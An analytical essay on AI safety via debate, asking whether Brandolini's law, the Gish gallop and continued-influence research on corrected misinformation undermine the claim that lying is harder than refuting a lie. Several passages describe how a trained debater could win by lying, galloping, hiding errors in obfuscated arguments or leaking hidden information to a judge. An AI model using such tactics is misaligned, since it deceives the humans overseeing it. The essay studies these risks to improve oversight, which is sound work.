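# Bullshit asymmetry and misinformation research as evidence against AI safety via debate

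## The claim that refuting a lie is cheaper than telling one

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check for themselves. Two systems argue against each other, a human judge picks the winner, and training reinforces the behaviour that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a problem that grows as AI systems become more capable. People can demonstrate some tasks to a machine, while for others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, they can only recognise a good result. On still harder tasks, people cannot reliably judge even the finished answer, because its flaws are too subtle to spot. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science, whose full output even an expert would struggle to judge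 directly. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and debate remains one of the main approaches to it.

The debate proposal depends on the claim that, under the rules of the game, lying is harder than exposing a lie. Many people would doubt this. The usual complaint about public argument is that lies are harder to refute than to tell, and psychologists have found that people go on using false information after learning that it is false.

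### The game

Both debaters receive the same question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner by a plain-language rule, such as who "said the most useful true thing". The result is zero-sum, meaning one side's win is the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which trains by playing against itself as Go programs do. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

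Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early would have missed either the passport problem or its solution. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters do not list the beaches or average temperatures, and one who switches to Hawaii loses. The debate follows a single line through the huge tree of possible arguments. The idea is that if both players are strong, that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can watch one game of Go between two professionals and learn which of them is probably better.

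The debate proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If it is false, the same training rewards lies that go unrefuted. They add that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. The judge is a person, and how people respond to arguments can't be proved mathematically. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* therefore calls for careful experiments that build on what is already known about human thinking, and that most machine-learning researchers lack the training to run. Research on how people handle falsehoods is therefore evidence about the proposal, even if it didn't involve AI.

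### Counting primes

The central claim holds most clearly in an example from arithmetic. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^20, or 1,048,576. The right answer is 82,025, but Alice says 82,026. The judge cannot go through a million numbers but can add, subtract and test one number for primality.

Alice must now say how many of her primes lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635. Hers have to add up to 82,026, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. She splits that half, Bob points again, and so on. After 20 halvings only one number is left, and the judge can check that Alice's statement about it is wrong. Irving and colleagues give the example for numbers of any length. Doubling the range adds only one more halving, so a false count over a trillion numbers would take about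 40. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply, since her count for any half he challenged would have been correct.

The refutation works because a false total cannot consist of two true parts, and because Alice cannot change a figure once she has given it.

In this example, it was "harder to lie" only in the sense that Alice could not lie and win. Producing the lie took her no work, since anyone can write down a wrong number. Refuting it took Bob far more, because he had to know the true count for every range in dispute, and the best exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly with the square root of the range.

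The general result behind the example comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they require. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *H* alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater can give it a solution to check, it can answer those in NP. If Alice makes a statement *x* and Bob answers with *y*, Alice can force a win exactly when there is some *x* that *H* accepts against every possible *y*. Each further exchange adds another "some" or "every". When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can answer the questions in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters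 have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge has limited computing power but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues had less evidence about debates in ordinary language. They built a website where two people looked at a photograph and argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, before a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. Alice, who is honest, might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob has to call it a blade of grass, and Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit the surrounding facts, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult in informal play, but they ran no formal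 test.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which software debated over images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only the six pixels the debaters revealed. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest debater won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name the false digit in advance, a rule called precommitment, and 74.4% without that rule. But the debaters could not misreport a pixel and the judge was not a person, so the experiment does not show how people respond to false sentences.

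### The opposing argument

A case against the central claim can start from two observations about public argument and one about debate:

1. Refuting a false claim costs more than making it. This is Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it.
2. A refuted claim keeps some of its influence, even on people who have received the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.
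3. In a debate, the honest side defeats a false answer by refuting it before a human judge.
4. Debate may therefore favour the side that lies.

No prominent critic seems to have published this argument against AI debate. It combines research on misinformation with research on AI oversight, and is nobody's stated position. Debate does have critics, though one of them has softened. *The limits of AI safety via debate* includes a note in which its author reports thinking even better of the idea after discussing the objections.

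Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, come closest to addressing whether refuting a lie takes less effort than telling one. In their model, the world is a list of facts. Each turn, a debater truthfully reveals one fact, and the judge will hear only a limited number before settling on a best estimate. The true answer wins if it depends on no more facts than the honest side has turns. If it depends on even one more, the error can, in the worst case, be as large as the scale allows.

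Some questions are unfair in this model. Suppose the question is whether ten conditions all hold, and they do. The honest debater has to show all ten, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. If the judge starts with even odds on each condition and the debate lasts nine turns, the honest debater can raise the judge's estimate that all ten hold to no more than one half. Other questions allow for distraction. The dishonest debater reveals a fact that seems to rule out the true answer, and the judge's estimate drops to zero until the honest debater reveals a second fact that corrects it. Kovařík and Carey then let the correction require *k* facts, so that one turn of distraction uses up *k* turns of explanation. When *k* is ten, correcting a distraction takes ten times as many turns as creating it, which is the order of magnitude Brandolini described, even though neither debater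 has said anything false.

The model leaves out the device that rescued Bob in the prime-counting game, because its debaters can reveal single facts but cannot make a summary claim and stand by it. If the honest side could say "all ten conditions hold, so name one that fails", the opponent would have to choose, and the judge would check one condition instead of ten. Kovařík and Carey themselves think that commitments and high-level claims "seem critical for the success of debate". I take their result as a warning about debates without such moves, not about debate in general.

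Distortions that take little effort can also affect the judge's reasoning. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) includes specifications for speakers who use devices such as the straw man and the false dilemma. In its courtroom example, the defence argues that one timestamp is uncertain, and the other side recasts this as a demand to ignore all electronic evidence. The recasting takes one sentence, but undoing it requires restating the original point, showing the difference and returning to the timestamp. Irving and colleagues raise a related worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They ask whether any argument from Bob will change the judge's mind if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts.

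The premises still don't establish the conclusion. It follows only if the honest debater faces the same difficulties that make refuting a lie laborious in public, and if a lie keeps enough influence after it is corrected to change who wins.

### What "harder" can mean

"Harder" can refer to the effort of finding the error, the time it takes to explain it, the judge's effort to follow the explanation, or the chance that the judge's verdict changes. A debate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

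Finding the error was the hard part of the prime-counting game, and the PSPACE proof removes that difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger Alice might lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. But equal strength does not always help. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate with reasonable effort. Bob may then be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show where the argument fails.

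Explaining an error can be quick even when finding it was slow, as Bob's 20 choices show. In Kovařík and Carey's model, both debaters know every fact from the start, so finding the error takes no work, but the honest side loses because it runs out of turns to explain it. Brandolini's "energy" covers both kinds of work without separating them.

Debate also requires effort from the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it to a single inference about "functors" and "adjoints". The judge does not know these words but can see that the last statement follows from three that both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but is not. They also consider a debate of 100 statements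 in which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. Such a judge might lose track of the argument even if every step can be checked.

Belief bias could keep a judge from changing the verdict even if they follow the whole debate. Measuring this bias requires knowing what the judge believed beforehand. For this reason, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) elicits judges' prior beliefs, in addition to the usual measure of whether they reach the right answer.

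A judge can also rule for the honest side while keeping a vague suspicion that the other side had a point. Only the ruling counts for training, so this lingering influence matters to the central claim only when it changes the decision. It may matter for other reasons, because a correct verdict does not guarantee that the debate had no other effect on the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that wins correctly but chooses, among the reports that would win, those that also convey information about an unrelated hidden variable. In the paper's mathematical model, small biases of this kind do not change the outcome of the debate, but the information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

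### Lies and bullshit

The central claim is about lies, while Brandolini's law is about bullshit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the two in his essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986. A liar cares about the truth and tries to hide it, whereas a bullshitter speaks to persuade and does not care whether the words are true, though some may be. Bullshitting does not require a view of what is true, as lying does, which helps explain why people can produce so much bullshit.

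Alice's lie was easy for Bob to challenge because she gave a definite count, which he could split into parts. If she had said only that there are more primes than mathematicians like to admit, he would have had no count to split. The game partly guards against such vagueness. Both debaters state an answer at the start, and Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unresolved.

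It is unclear whether a trained debater would produce lies or bullshit. Each debater chooses its own answer, so none is assigned the wrong side, which Irving and colleagues count as a reason for optimism. But debaters are rewarded for winning, and truth affects the reward only through the judge's decision. That makes a debater closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter, who is indifferent to the truth, than to his liar. If the central claim holds and refuting a lie is easier than telling one, this indifference is harmless because the true answer also wins. If the claim fails, the honest debater may face an opponent with no fixed story to contradict, and have to spend its first turns getting a definite statement to refute.

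## Brandolini's law and the Gish gallop: what it costs to answer every claim

Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted his adage on Twitter in January 2013. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched a political talk show on which the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio attacked each other. According to the University of Sydney (2022), Brandolini noticed that the false claims were easy to make and hard to debunk, and he coined the law on the spot. It spread in 2014, after somebody tweeted a picture of a slide from one of his conference talks. The adage's "order of magnitude" means a factor of ten, but Brandolini based it on what he had seen on television, not on measurement.

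The complaint behind Brandolini's law is much older. In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat wrote that his opponents could state a half-truth in very few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show that it was incomplete. Jonathan Swift had complained in 1710 that falsehood flies and truth comes limping after it. People who cite Brandolini often conflate Bastiat's point, that refuting a claim takes more work than making it, with Swift's, that the truth arrives late.

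*Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) found that the first fact-check of a claim in a given country appears, on average, after the claim has received about 35% of the attention it will get there. This delay is a problem for newspapers and social media, where many readers have moved on before the correction arrives. It matters much less in a debate with fixed turns, because the judge hears both sides before deciding. The work of answering each claim could still be a problem in such a debate.

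### Eight months spent on one magazine article

Phil Williamson (2016) gave a detailed account of his attempt at refutation in the *Nature* article *Take the time and effort to correct misinformation*, and wrote that Brandolini's law "certainly applies" to his case. He had coordinated Britain's research programme on ocean acidification, the fall in the pH of seawater as it absorbs carbon dioxide. The programme's roughly 100 researchers produced about 250 peer-reviewed papers.

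On 30 April 2016 *The Spectator*, a British weekly magazine, published an article by James Delingpole that called concern about ocean acidification a "scaremongering theory". Delingpole wrote that acidification posed no threat to marine life, and that a few hours of basic research could have settled the matter for almost no money.

According to DeSmog's *Scientists Say UK Press Regulator IPSO Lacks Competence To Protect Readers* (2017), Williamson first sent the magazine two emails, four days apart, setting out the errors in detail and asking for a right of reply. He got no response. He then published a rebuttal in another magazine, *The Marine Biologist*, and by his account Delingpole answered on the website Breitbart that Williamson's work should be squashed like a slug. In late August he complained to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the self-regulator for much of the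 British press.

Delingpole had written that two American scientists produced a chart in 2004 linking carbon dioxide to falling ocean pH, and that they started it in 1988 and ignored a century of earlier records that showed no fall. Williamson replied in The Independent's *Science loses out to uninformed opinion on climate change* that the chart ran from 1850 to 2100, and that it left out no data because it showed an idealised relationship the scientists had derived from theory. He added that the early measurements were so unreliable that combining them gave physically impossible jumps in the ocean's pH from one year to the next, and that the new analysis of them had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. A reader can understand Delingpole's accusation without knowing any of this, but to see why it fails, the reader has to learn what kind of chart it was and how people measured pH a hundred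 years ago.

IPSO decided against Williamson on 14 December 2016 and published its decision on 5 January 2017, just over eight months after the article appeared. His appeal also failed. In *08168-16 Williamson v The Spectator* (2017), IPSO's committee did not decide whether Delingpole was right about the oceans, because it said its role did not include making findings of fact or resolving conflicting evidence. It considered whether the magazine had taken care over accuracy and had distinguished comment from fact, and it concluded that the article was clearly a comment piece. It considered the misdated chart an insignificant inaccuracy, along with the claim that one government department had paid for the research when several agencies had.

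Williamson doesn't say how many hours he spent and could not know how many Delingpole spent, so his case cannot supply a ratio between them. The eight months also include time spent waiting. Much of the burden came from the setting, in which the magazine could ignore his emails, Delingpole could reply with an insult, and the one body that could order a correction declined to say who was right. An AI debater has to answer in the same exchange, before a judge who must pick a winner. Those rules would have spared Williamson the emails and the months of waiting, but he would still have had to explain the chart.

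He thought the effort worthwhile because he was writing for open-minded readers rather than for the author. Likewise, an honest AI debater has to persuade the judge but doesn't need to convince its opponent.

### The time it takes to check a claim

Several people have timed how long it takes to check a claim. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) gave paid online workers 500 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The workers had a search bar that blocked known fact-checking sites. They had to call each claim true, false or in the middle, and justify the answer in at least 20 words. They took 8.8 minutes per claim on average. Graduate students who volunteered for a smaller version of the task took about twice as long and were more accurate.

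Background notes on each claim cut the workers' time to around 7 minutes and improved their accuracy. But about 45% of the workers who received the best notes never used the search bar, and checks without a search were less accurate. Professionals take longer than either group, needing between 15 minutes and a day for a single claim, according to an earlier estimate cited by Fan and colleagues.

The journalist Brooke Borel, who wrote a handbook on fact-checking, timed herself checking an excerpt for Popular Science's *Can AI solve the internet's fake news problem?* in 2018. The excerpt was the first 300 words of a story about polar ice from Infowars, a website known for conspiracy theories. The opening sentence claimed that NASA's satellite data showed no significant retreat of the ice caps since 1979, and it linked to a defunct university website. Borel emailed the university, which put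 her in touch with a researcher who had worked on the site. He told her that he could not reconcile the sentence with what the site used to show. She then found a journal article on trends in sea ice and interviewed its author, a NASA scientist, who showed her where the story distorted the data. All but two of the excerpt's 16 sentences turned out to be wrong or misleading, and checking them all took six hours, or about 22 minutes a sentence.

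None of these figures supports "an order of magnitude", because they leave out the time it took to make the claims. The online workers' 8.8 minutes is close to Brandolini's factor of ten if a claim took one minute to make, but if the claim took ten minutes, checking it was faster than making it.

Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for the broadcaster Radio-Canada, said that one video about COVID-19 had taken its maker 15 minutes, while he had needed three days to check the claims, call experts, transcribe the interviews and write something readable. Counting eight-hour days, he took 96 times as long. But Yates was describing a case that had exasperated him, and he spent part of the three days writing for the public, which a debater would not have to do.

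The false claims people remember are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that caught on. Most nonsense convinces nobody, so nobody bothers to refute it. Refutations can also be reused. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) recommends answering many repeats of a claim with one article, though with some care, since a claim about infection rates may be wrong today and correct next week. Both points suggest that the average false claim takes less effort to deal with than the adage implies.

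However, the average may be the wrong figure for AI debate, because training a debater to win rewards it for finding the false claims that take its opponent the most effort to refute. Even if most false claims were easy to answer, training could steer the debater towards the hard ones.

### When the asymmetry holds

The statistician Andrew Gelman asked when Brandolini's principle holds and suggested two reasons why it might. One is that people apply unequal standards of evidence. It is much easier to suggest that something might be true than to demonstrate conclusively that it is false. His example was cold fusion, where a single experiment with odd results got a great deal of attention and other scientists then had to work hard to find out what had gone wrong. The other is that people who bullshit may also be more likely to misrepresent evidence, refuse to correct their errors and intimidate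 critics, so critics may decide that arguing with them is not worth it.

The unequal standard depends partly on what the refuter has to show. Gelman pointed out that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to prove that beautiful parents are not more likely than others to have daughters. It is easier to show that the evidence for the idea is extremely weak. In an AI debate, the judge's instructions determine whether the honest debater has to disprove a claim or has the much easier job of showing that its support fails.

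Gelman's readers also offered cases in which the asymmetry runs the other way. Mathematicians can quickly dismiss many supposed proofs of famous unsolved problems, which presumably took longer to write. Gelman accepted the example of Brian Wansink, a food researcher whose work critics found to be full of errors. He agreed that exposing the errors took effort, but much less than Wansink had put into decades of research. Another reader replied that the effort of refuting Wansink should include removing his conclusions from popular advice about eating. That would add a lot of work, but a debater only has to win one exchange, not clear a false idea out of public circulation.

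These cases fit a view of criticism that goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Elliot Temple, who writes about Popper's philosophy, applies this reasoning to Brandolini's adage, arguing that one decisive error refutes an idea, however little effort it took to produce. The prime-counting game works the same way, because the judge can refute Alice's false total by checking a single number.

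The logic is sound, but people can still decline to treat an error as decisive. The physicist Terry Sloan complained to the press regulator IPSO about a 2015 *Sunday Telegraph* article by Christopher Booker, which said that adjustments to temperature records went "invariably in one direction". One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and Sloan sent a graph showing that roughly half of the adjustments went up and half went down. *Press complaints process is 'exercise in futility' for scientists* (Williamson and Sloan, 2017) reports that IPSO called the claim an "element of hyperbole" and rejected the complaint, though it said that the newspaper had come close to the limit of what was acceptable.

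It is also unclear how much of an argument a single error refutes. Showing that one condition fails is enough to refute a claim that ten conditions all hold, but if someone gives ten separate reasons for a conclusion, refuting one leaves the other nine.

### The Gish gallop

A speaker can exploit this asymmetry by making doubtful claims faster than an opponent can deal with them, since each takes longer to refute than to state. In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this tactic the Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, a creationist who used it in public debates about evolution. An opponent who answers a few of the claims carefully leaves the rest unanswered, and may seem to know too little about the subject to an audience that does not recognise the tactic.

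The conventions of competitive debate can reward the Gish gallop. Irving and colleagues note that debaters lose credit if they fail to respond to all of their opponent's arguments. In American policy debate, judges commonly treat an unanswered argument as conceded, and some teams speak very fast to fit more arguments in.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 600 seconds, and that a claim takes 10 seconds to assert and 100 seconds to refute, which is exactly Brandolini's factor of ten. The liar can make 60 claims and the honest debater can answer six. If unanswered claims count as conceded, 54 of the liar's claims stand. Giving both sides more time does not help, because the share of claims that get an answer is the time needed to assert one divided by the time needed to refute one. With 6,000 seconds a side, the liar makes 600 claims and the honest debater answers 60, which is still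 a tenth.

The broadcaster Mehdi Hasan advises people who face a Gish gallop to choose the weakest claim, refute it without moving on, and tell the audience what the opponent is doing. This leaves nearly all the other claims unanswered. It works only if the audience agrees that one bad claim discredits the rest, and in a public debate the speaker has to persuade them of that during the debate itself.

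### One flaw is enough

In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues want the judge to accept a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments as a sufficient rebuttal, even if the opponent gave several. Without this rule, a debate could not follow a single line through the tree of possible arguments.

In the illustrative debate, the honest side now needs only one refutation, which takes 100 seconds and leaves 500 to defend it. The other 59 claims need no reply, and each was a risk to the liar because the honest side could have targeted any false one. The outcome now depends on whether one refutation fits into the available time, not on the ratio between asserting and refuting. In 600 seconds, the honest debater could give a refutation 60 times as long as the claim. The rule doesn't help when even one refutation is too long, as happens with arguments whose error neither side can locate.

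IPSO had handled Williamson's complaint in nearly the opposite way. It considered his objections one by one and found that none identified a significant inaccuracy, so making many objections did not help him. Under a one-flaw rule, he could have dropped his objections to the chart and the funding and challenged only the statement that marine life had "nothing whatsoever to fear".

The rule can also hurt the honest debater. Suppose an honest case also contains 60 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.99^60, or about 55%. So the case contains at least one error about 45% of the time, and an opponent who can find it can use it to win.

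| Claims in the honest case | Chance of at least one error, if each claim has a 1% chance | The same, if each claim has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 60 | 45.3% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

An honest debater can protect itself by making fewer claims. Six claims carry a risk of about 6%, and the rule gives both sides a reason to keep their cases short. This helps when a short case is possible, but some true answers depend on many facts, and a debater defending such an answer has to be right about nearly all of them.

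The rule also encourages a tactic that some writers call the reverse Gish gallop, or weaponised pedantry. A speaker waits for a small slip, such as "40" where the right figure is 43, and uses it to suggest that everything else the opponent said is careless. Williamson's corrections could have been attacked this way. In *The Independent* he dated the disputed chart to 2006, while IPSO's ruling records him as dating it to 2008. The discrepancy has no bearing on whether the sea is becoming more acidic.

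A sensible judge would therefore ignore trivial errors, but a liar can then ask the judge to treat serious errors as trivial too. *The Spectator* admitted to IPSO that the article had misdated the chart but said that this was not significant in a brief summary of a complex debate, and IPSO ruled in its favour on that point. The one-flaw rule thus depends on the judge's ability to tell damaging errors from harmless ones in subjects that the judge does not understand well. Irving and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the behaviour of imperfect debaters will depend on how much the judge values better arguments relative to exposed flaws. They do not say what the judge should do when each side has exposed a flaw in the other.

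One of the variations on debate from Irving and colleagues would reduce the damage from honest mistakes. A fresh debater speaks at each step and the judge scores each step separately, so nobody has a reason to defend an earlier speaker's misstatement. But the judge then has to decide whether a statement in the middle of a debate was good or bad, which they think may be much harder than choosing an overall winner.

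### Weak evidence and moving stories

Irving and colleagues also worry about arguments from probability. Many good arguments combine several pieces of evidence that are each too weak to be convincing alone. An opponent can find something wrong with each piece, even though the conclusion may still be well supported.

Research on ocean acidification is an example. *The Spectator* defended its article to IPSO by citing a study of 465 experiments, which found that 95% had a weakness in their design or did not report their methods in enough detail. Read strictly, the one-flaw rule would let a debater defeat the scientists' case by pointing to a flaw in almost any of those experiments. But Williamson's case did not depend on any one experiment. He described the evidence as combining experiments, field observations and theory.

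Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. This is fairer, but it makes the judge's task harder. Suppose a debater offers five independent points and claims 80% confidence in each. Even if that confidence is right, at least one of the five will be false about two times in three, so a false point is weak evidence that the debater was overconfident. The judge has to decide whether 80% was too high for that point given what was known, and Irving and colleagues concede that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge. They say that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

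Irving and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about combining the evidence. One debater could summarise all of it and let the other challenge any part of the summary, until the dispute comes down to a single consideration. This works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as the counts of primes did. They are unsure whether it gives the right result in general, and a person weighing evidence from experiments, observations and theory does not combine it by simple addition.

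The judge also has to apply the one-flaw rule when a claim is emotionally convincing. Irving and colleagues imagine that Bob makes two points, one more emotionally convincing than the other, and Alice shows that the less convincing one is misleading. That is enough under the rule, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the point she did not address. Irving and colleagues say judges may find the rule unintuitive, in which case explicit instructions will be important.

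Alice could instead attack the moving point, if it is false and she can show it. A shrewd opponent would make its most moving point true, or at least very hard to check, and put the falsehood in a duller one. If Alice refutes that falsehood, the judge must follow the instruction and give her the win while the best story in the debate is still unanswered. That is difficult for someone who has just heard the story, and Irving and colleagues did not test whether people can do it.

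### Precommitment and the handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested precommitment in their experiment with handwritten digits. The debaters were two copies of a search program, and each game used either four or six pixels.

| Pixels revealed | Classifier's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's wins without precommitment | Honest side's wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
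| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment raised the honest side's win rate by 14.5 percentage points when the players revealed six pixels, and by 25.5 points when they revealed only four. The players, images and classifier were the same with and without precommitment, so the difference comes from the rule.

Without precommitment, the liar won if the classifier settled on any wrong digit. The honest player had to defend the truth against nine alternatives at once, and the liar could see how the game was going before choosing one. With precommitment, the honest player knew from the start which digit it had to rule out. The liar still had an advantage, because Irving and colleagues played out all nine false digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded.

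The rule also made the order of moves matter less. With four pixels and no precommitment, the honest side won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. This is because the second player can respond to what the first has revealed. With precommitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

A different rule seems to have helped the liar. Players could reveal only the bright pixels that made up the digit, not the dark background. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the ban on dark pixels is the likely cause. An honest player could have disproved an 8 in one move by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules did not allow it.

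So the experiment is good evidence that the rules of a debate can determine how often lies succeed. It is much weaker evidence about Brandolini's law, because each side revealed one pixel at a time and both revealed the same number. Answering a claim therefore never took more effort than making one, and neither side could use a Gish gallop. The classifier also weighed all the pixels together, so the game did not test the one-flaw rule.

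A lying debater also could not fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the material that debaters reveal cannot itself be a lie. Borel had no such guarantee when she followed a link to a website that no longer existed. A debater who writes in sentences can misquote a source or misdescribe a chart, and the other side has to spend time correcting it. A human judge, unlike the classifier that judged the digit, can also start with an opinion and go on half-believing a claim after learning that it is false.

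## The warehouse fire experiments: what remains of a falsehood after correction

To measure how much a false claim still influences people after a correction, psychologists tell them a story, retract one detail and then ask them what happened. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced the method in 1988 with a report of a warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert reused the story in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), which gave the effect its name. Psychologists still use versions of the story.

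Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated one of Johnson and Seifert's experiments online. Their 78 participants read 15 short messages about the fire, one at a time, and could not go back. Message 6 implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders contributed to the fire. In message 13, some participants learned from a police investigator that the warehouse had contained no such materials, while the others learned only that the injured firefighters had left hospital.

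Participants then answered questions in their own words. Some questions tested their memory of the report. Others, such as why the fire spread so quickly, required an inference because the report did not give the answer. Participants scored one point for using the false claim if they blamed an exploding gas cylinder, and none if they blamed the bales of paper in the building. There were six inference questions, so scores could range from 0 to 6.

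Measuring the continued influence effect requires three groups. The first never reads about the paint and gas, the second reads about them and gets no correction, and the third reads about them and then gets the correction. Suppose these groups score 0.5, 4 and 2 on average. The false claim raised the score by 3.5 points, and the correction lowered it by 2. The remaining 1.5 points, the difference between the third group and the first, are the continued influence effect.

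Many experiments leave out the group that never reads the claim, so their results can't be used to calculate how much of the claim's influence remains after a correction. Connor Desai and Reimers, for example, didn't include this group. Their data were about 29 times more probable if the correction changed how often people used the claim than if it made no difference. This is strong evidence that the correction worked, but it doesn't show how much influence remained.

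A more recent experiment has the same gap. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 74 students news stories such as one about a bushfire, first blamed on arson and later on lightning. The students then rated their agreement with statements that someone who still suspected arson would tend to endorse. Their ratings, converted to a 0-to-1 scale, averaged 0.70 when the story contained no correction and 0.55 when it did. One of the statements was that the government should spend more on preventing arson. A person who had never heard of this fire might agree with that, so some of the 0.55 does not come from the false report.

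### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

One explanation, which psychologists call the model-updating account, is that readers build a mental model of the event in which the paint and gas explain the explosions, the fumes and the speed of the fire. A correction that removes the paint and gas leaves those details unexplained. Readers may then keep using the old cause because a complete account with a false part is easier to reason with than an incomplete one.

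According to the retrieval-failure account, readers store both the claim and the correction, and the problem arises later, during recall. When they are asked about the fumes, the gas cylinders come to mind automatically, while remembering the correction takes effort and sometimes fails.

These accounts lead to different predictions, though both could be true. If a falsehood persists because retracting it leaves the event unexplained, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause, and a falsehood should last longer when it explains the event than when it is a passing detail. If it persists because people fail to recall the correction, a memorable correction should help, and so should anything that reminds people of it when the question arises.

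In Johnson and Seifert's version of the fire, a message points to arson as another cause. According to the research summary in *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), alternative causes like this weaken the effect but often do not remove it. Connor Desai and Reimers could not tell whether the arson message did more than the correction alone, though their two groups had only 21 and 25 people.

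Johnson and Seifert found that people who received the correction straight away made as many inferences from the false claim as people who received it later in the report. This is evidence against another explanation, that people draw many conclusions from a false claim before they learn that it is false, and then can't trace and undo them all. If that were right, people corrected straight away should have made fewer inferences, because they had fewer conclusions to undo.

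Hey and colleagues' own experiment tests the mental model more directly. Its 435 participants read about a waterworks that shut down after people found dead fish in the water. The report blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then said there was no evidence against it. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a blogger with low credibility. Half of the participants learned the source just before reading each statement, and the other half learned it afterwards.

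The two accounts make different predictions about people who learn about the sources late. If people weigh their sources when they retrieve the statements to answer a question, this information should still matter. If sources matter because they affect the model that readers build, it should have no effect. Among participants who knew the sources in advance, a credible accuser strengthened the influence of the accusation and a credible corrector weakened it about equally. Among those who learned the sources late, neither source's credibility had a detectable effect. Hey and colleagues conclude that retrieval failure cannot be the whole explanation.

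Their results do not fit the model-updating account perfectly either. The researchers also asked participants how they understood the event after the accusation and again after the correction. When participants had known the sources in advance, their first understanding still predicted their final answers, even after allowing for their revised understanding. Hey and colleagues suggest that the correction produced a new version of the story while the old one remained available. They tested only one story, and the result needs to be replicated.

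Readers may also have a good reason not to accept a correction completely. In the fire report, they first read that there was gas and then that there was not, with no explanation of the mistake. A sensible person might give some weight to both statements. If so, psychologists are partly measuring doubt about the correction rather than a failure of memory.

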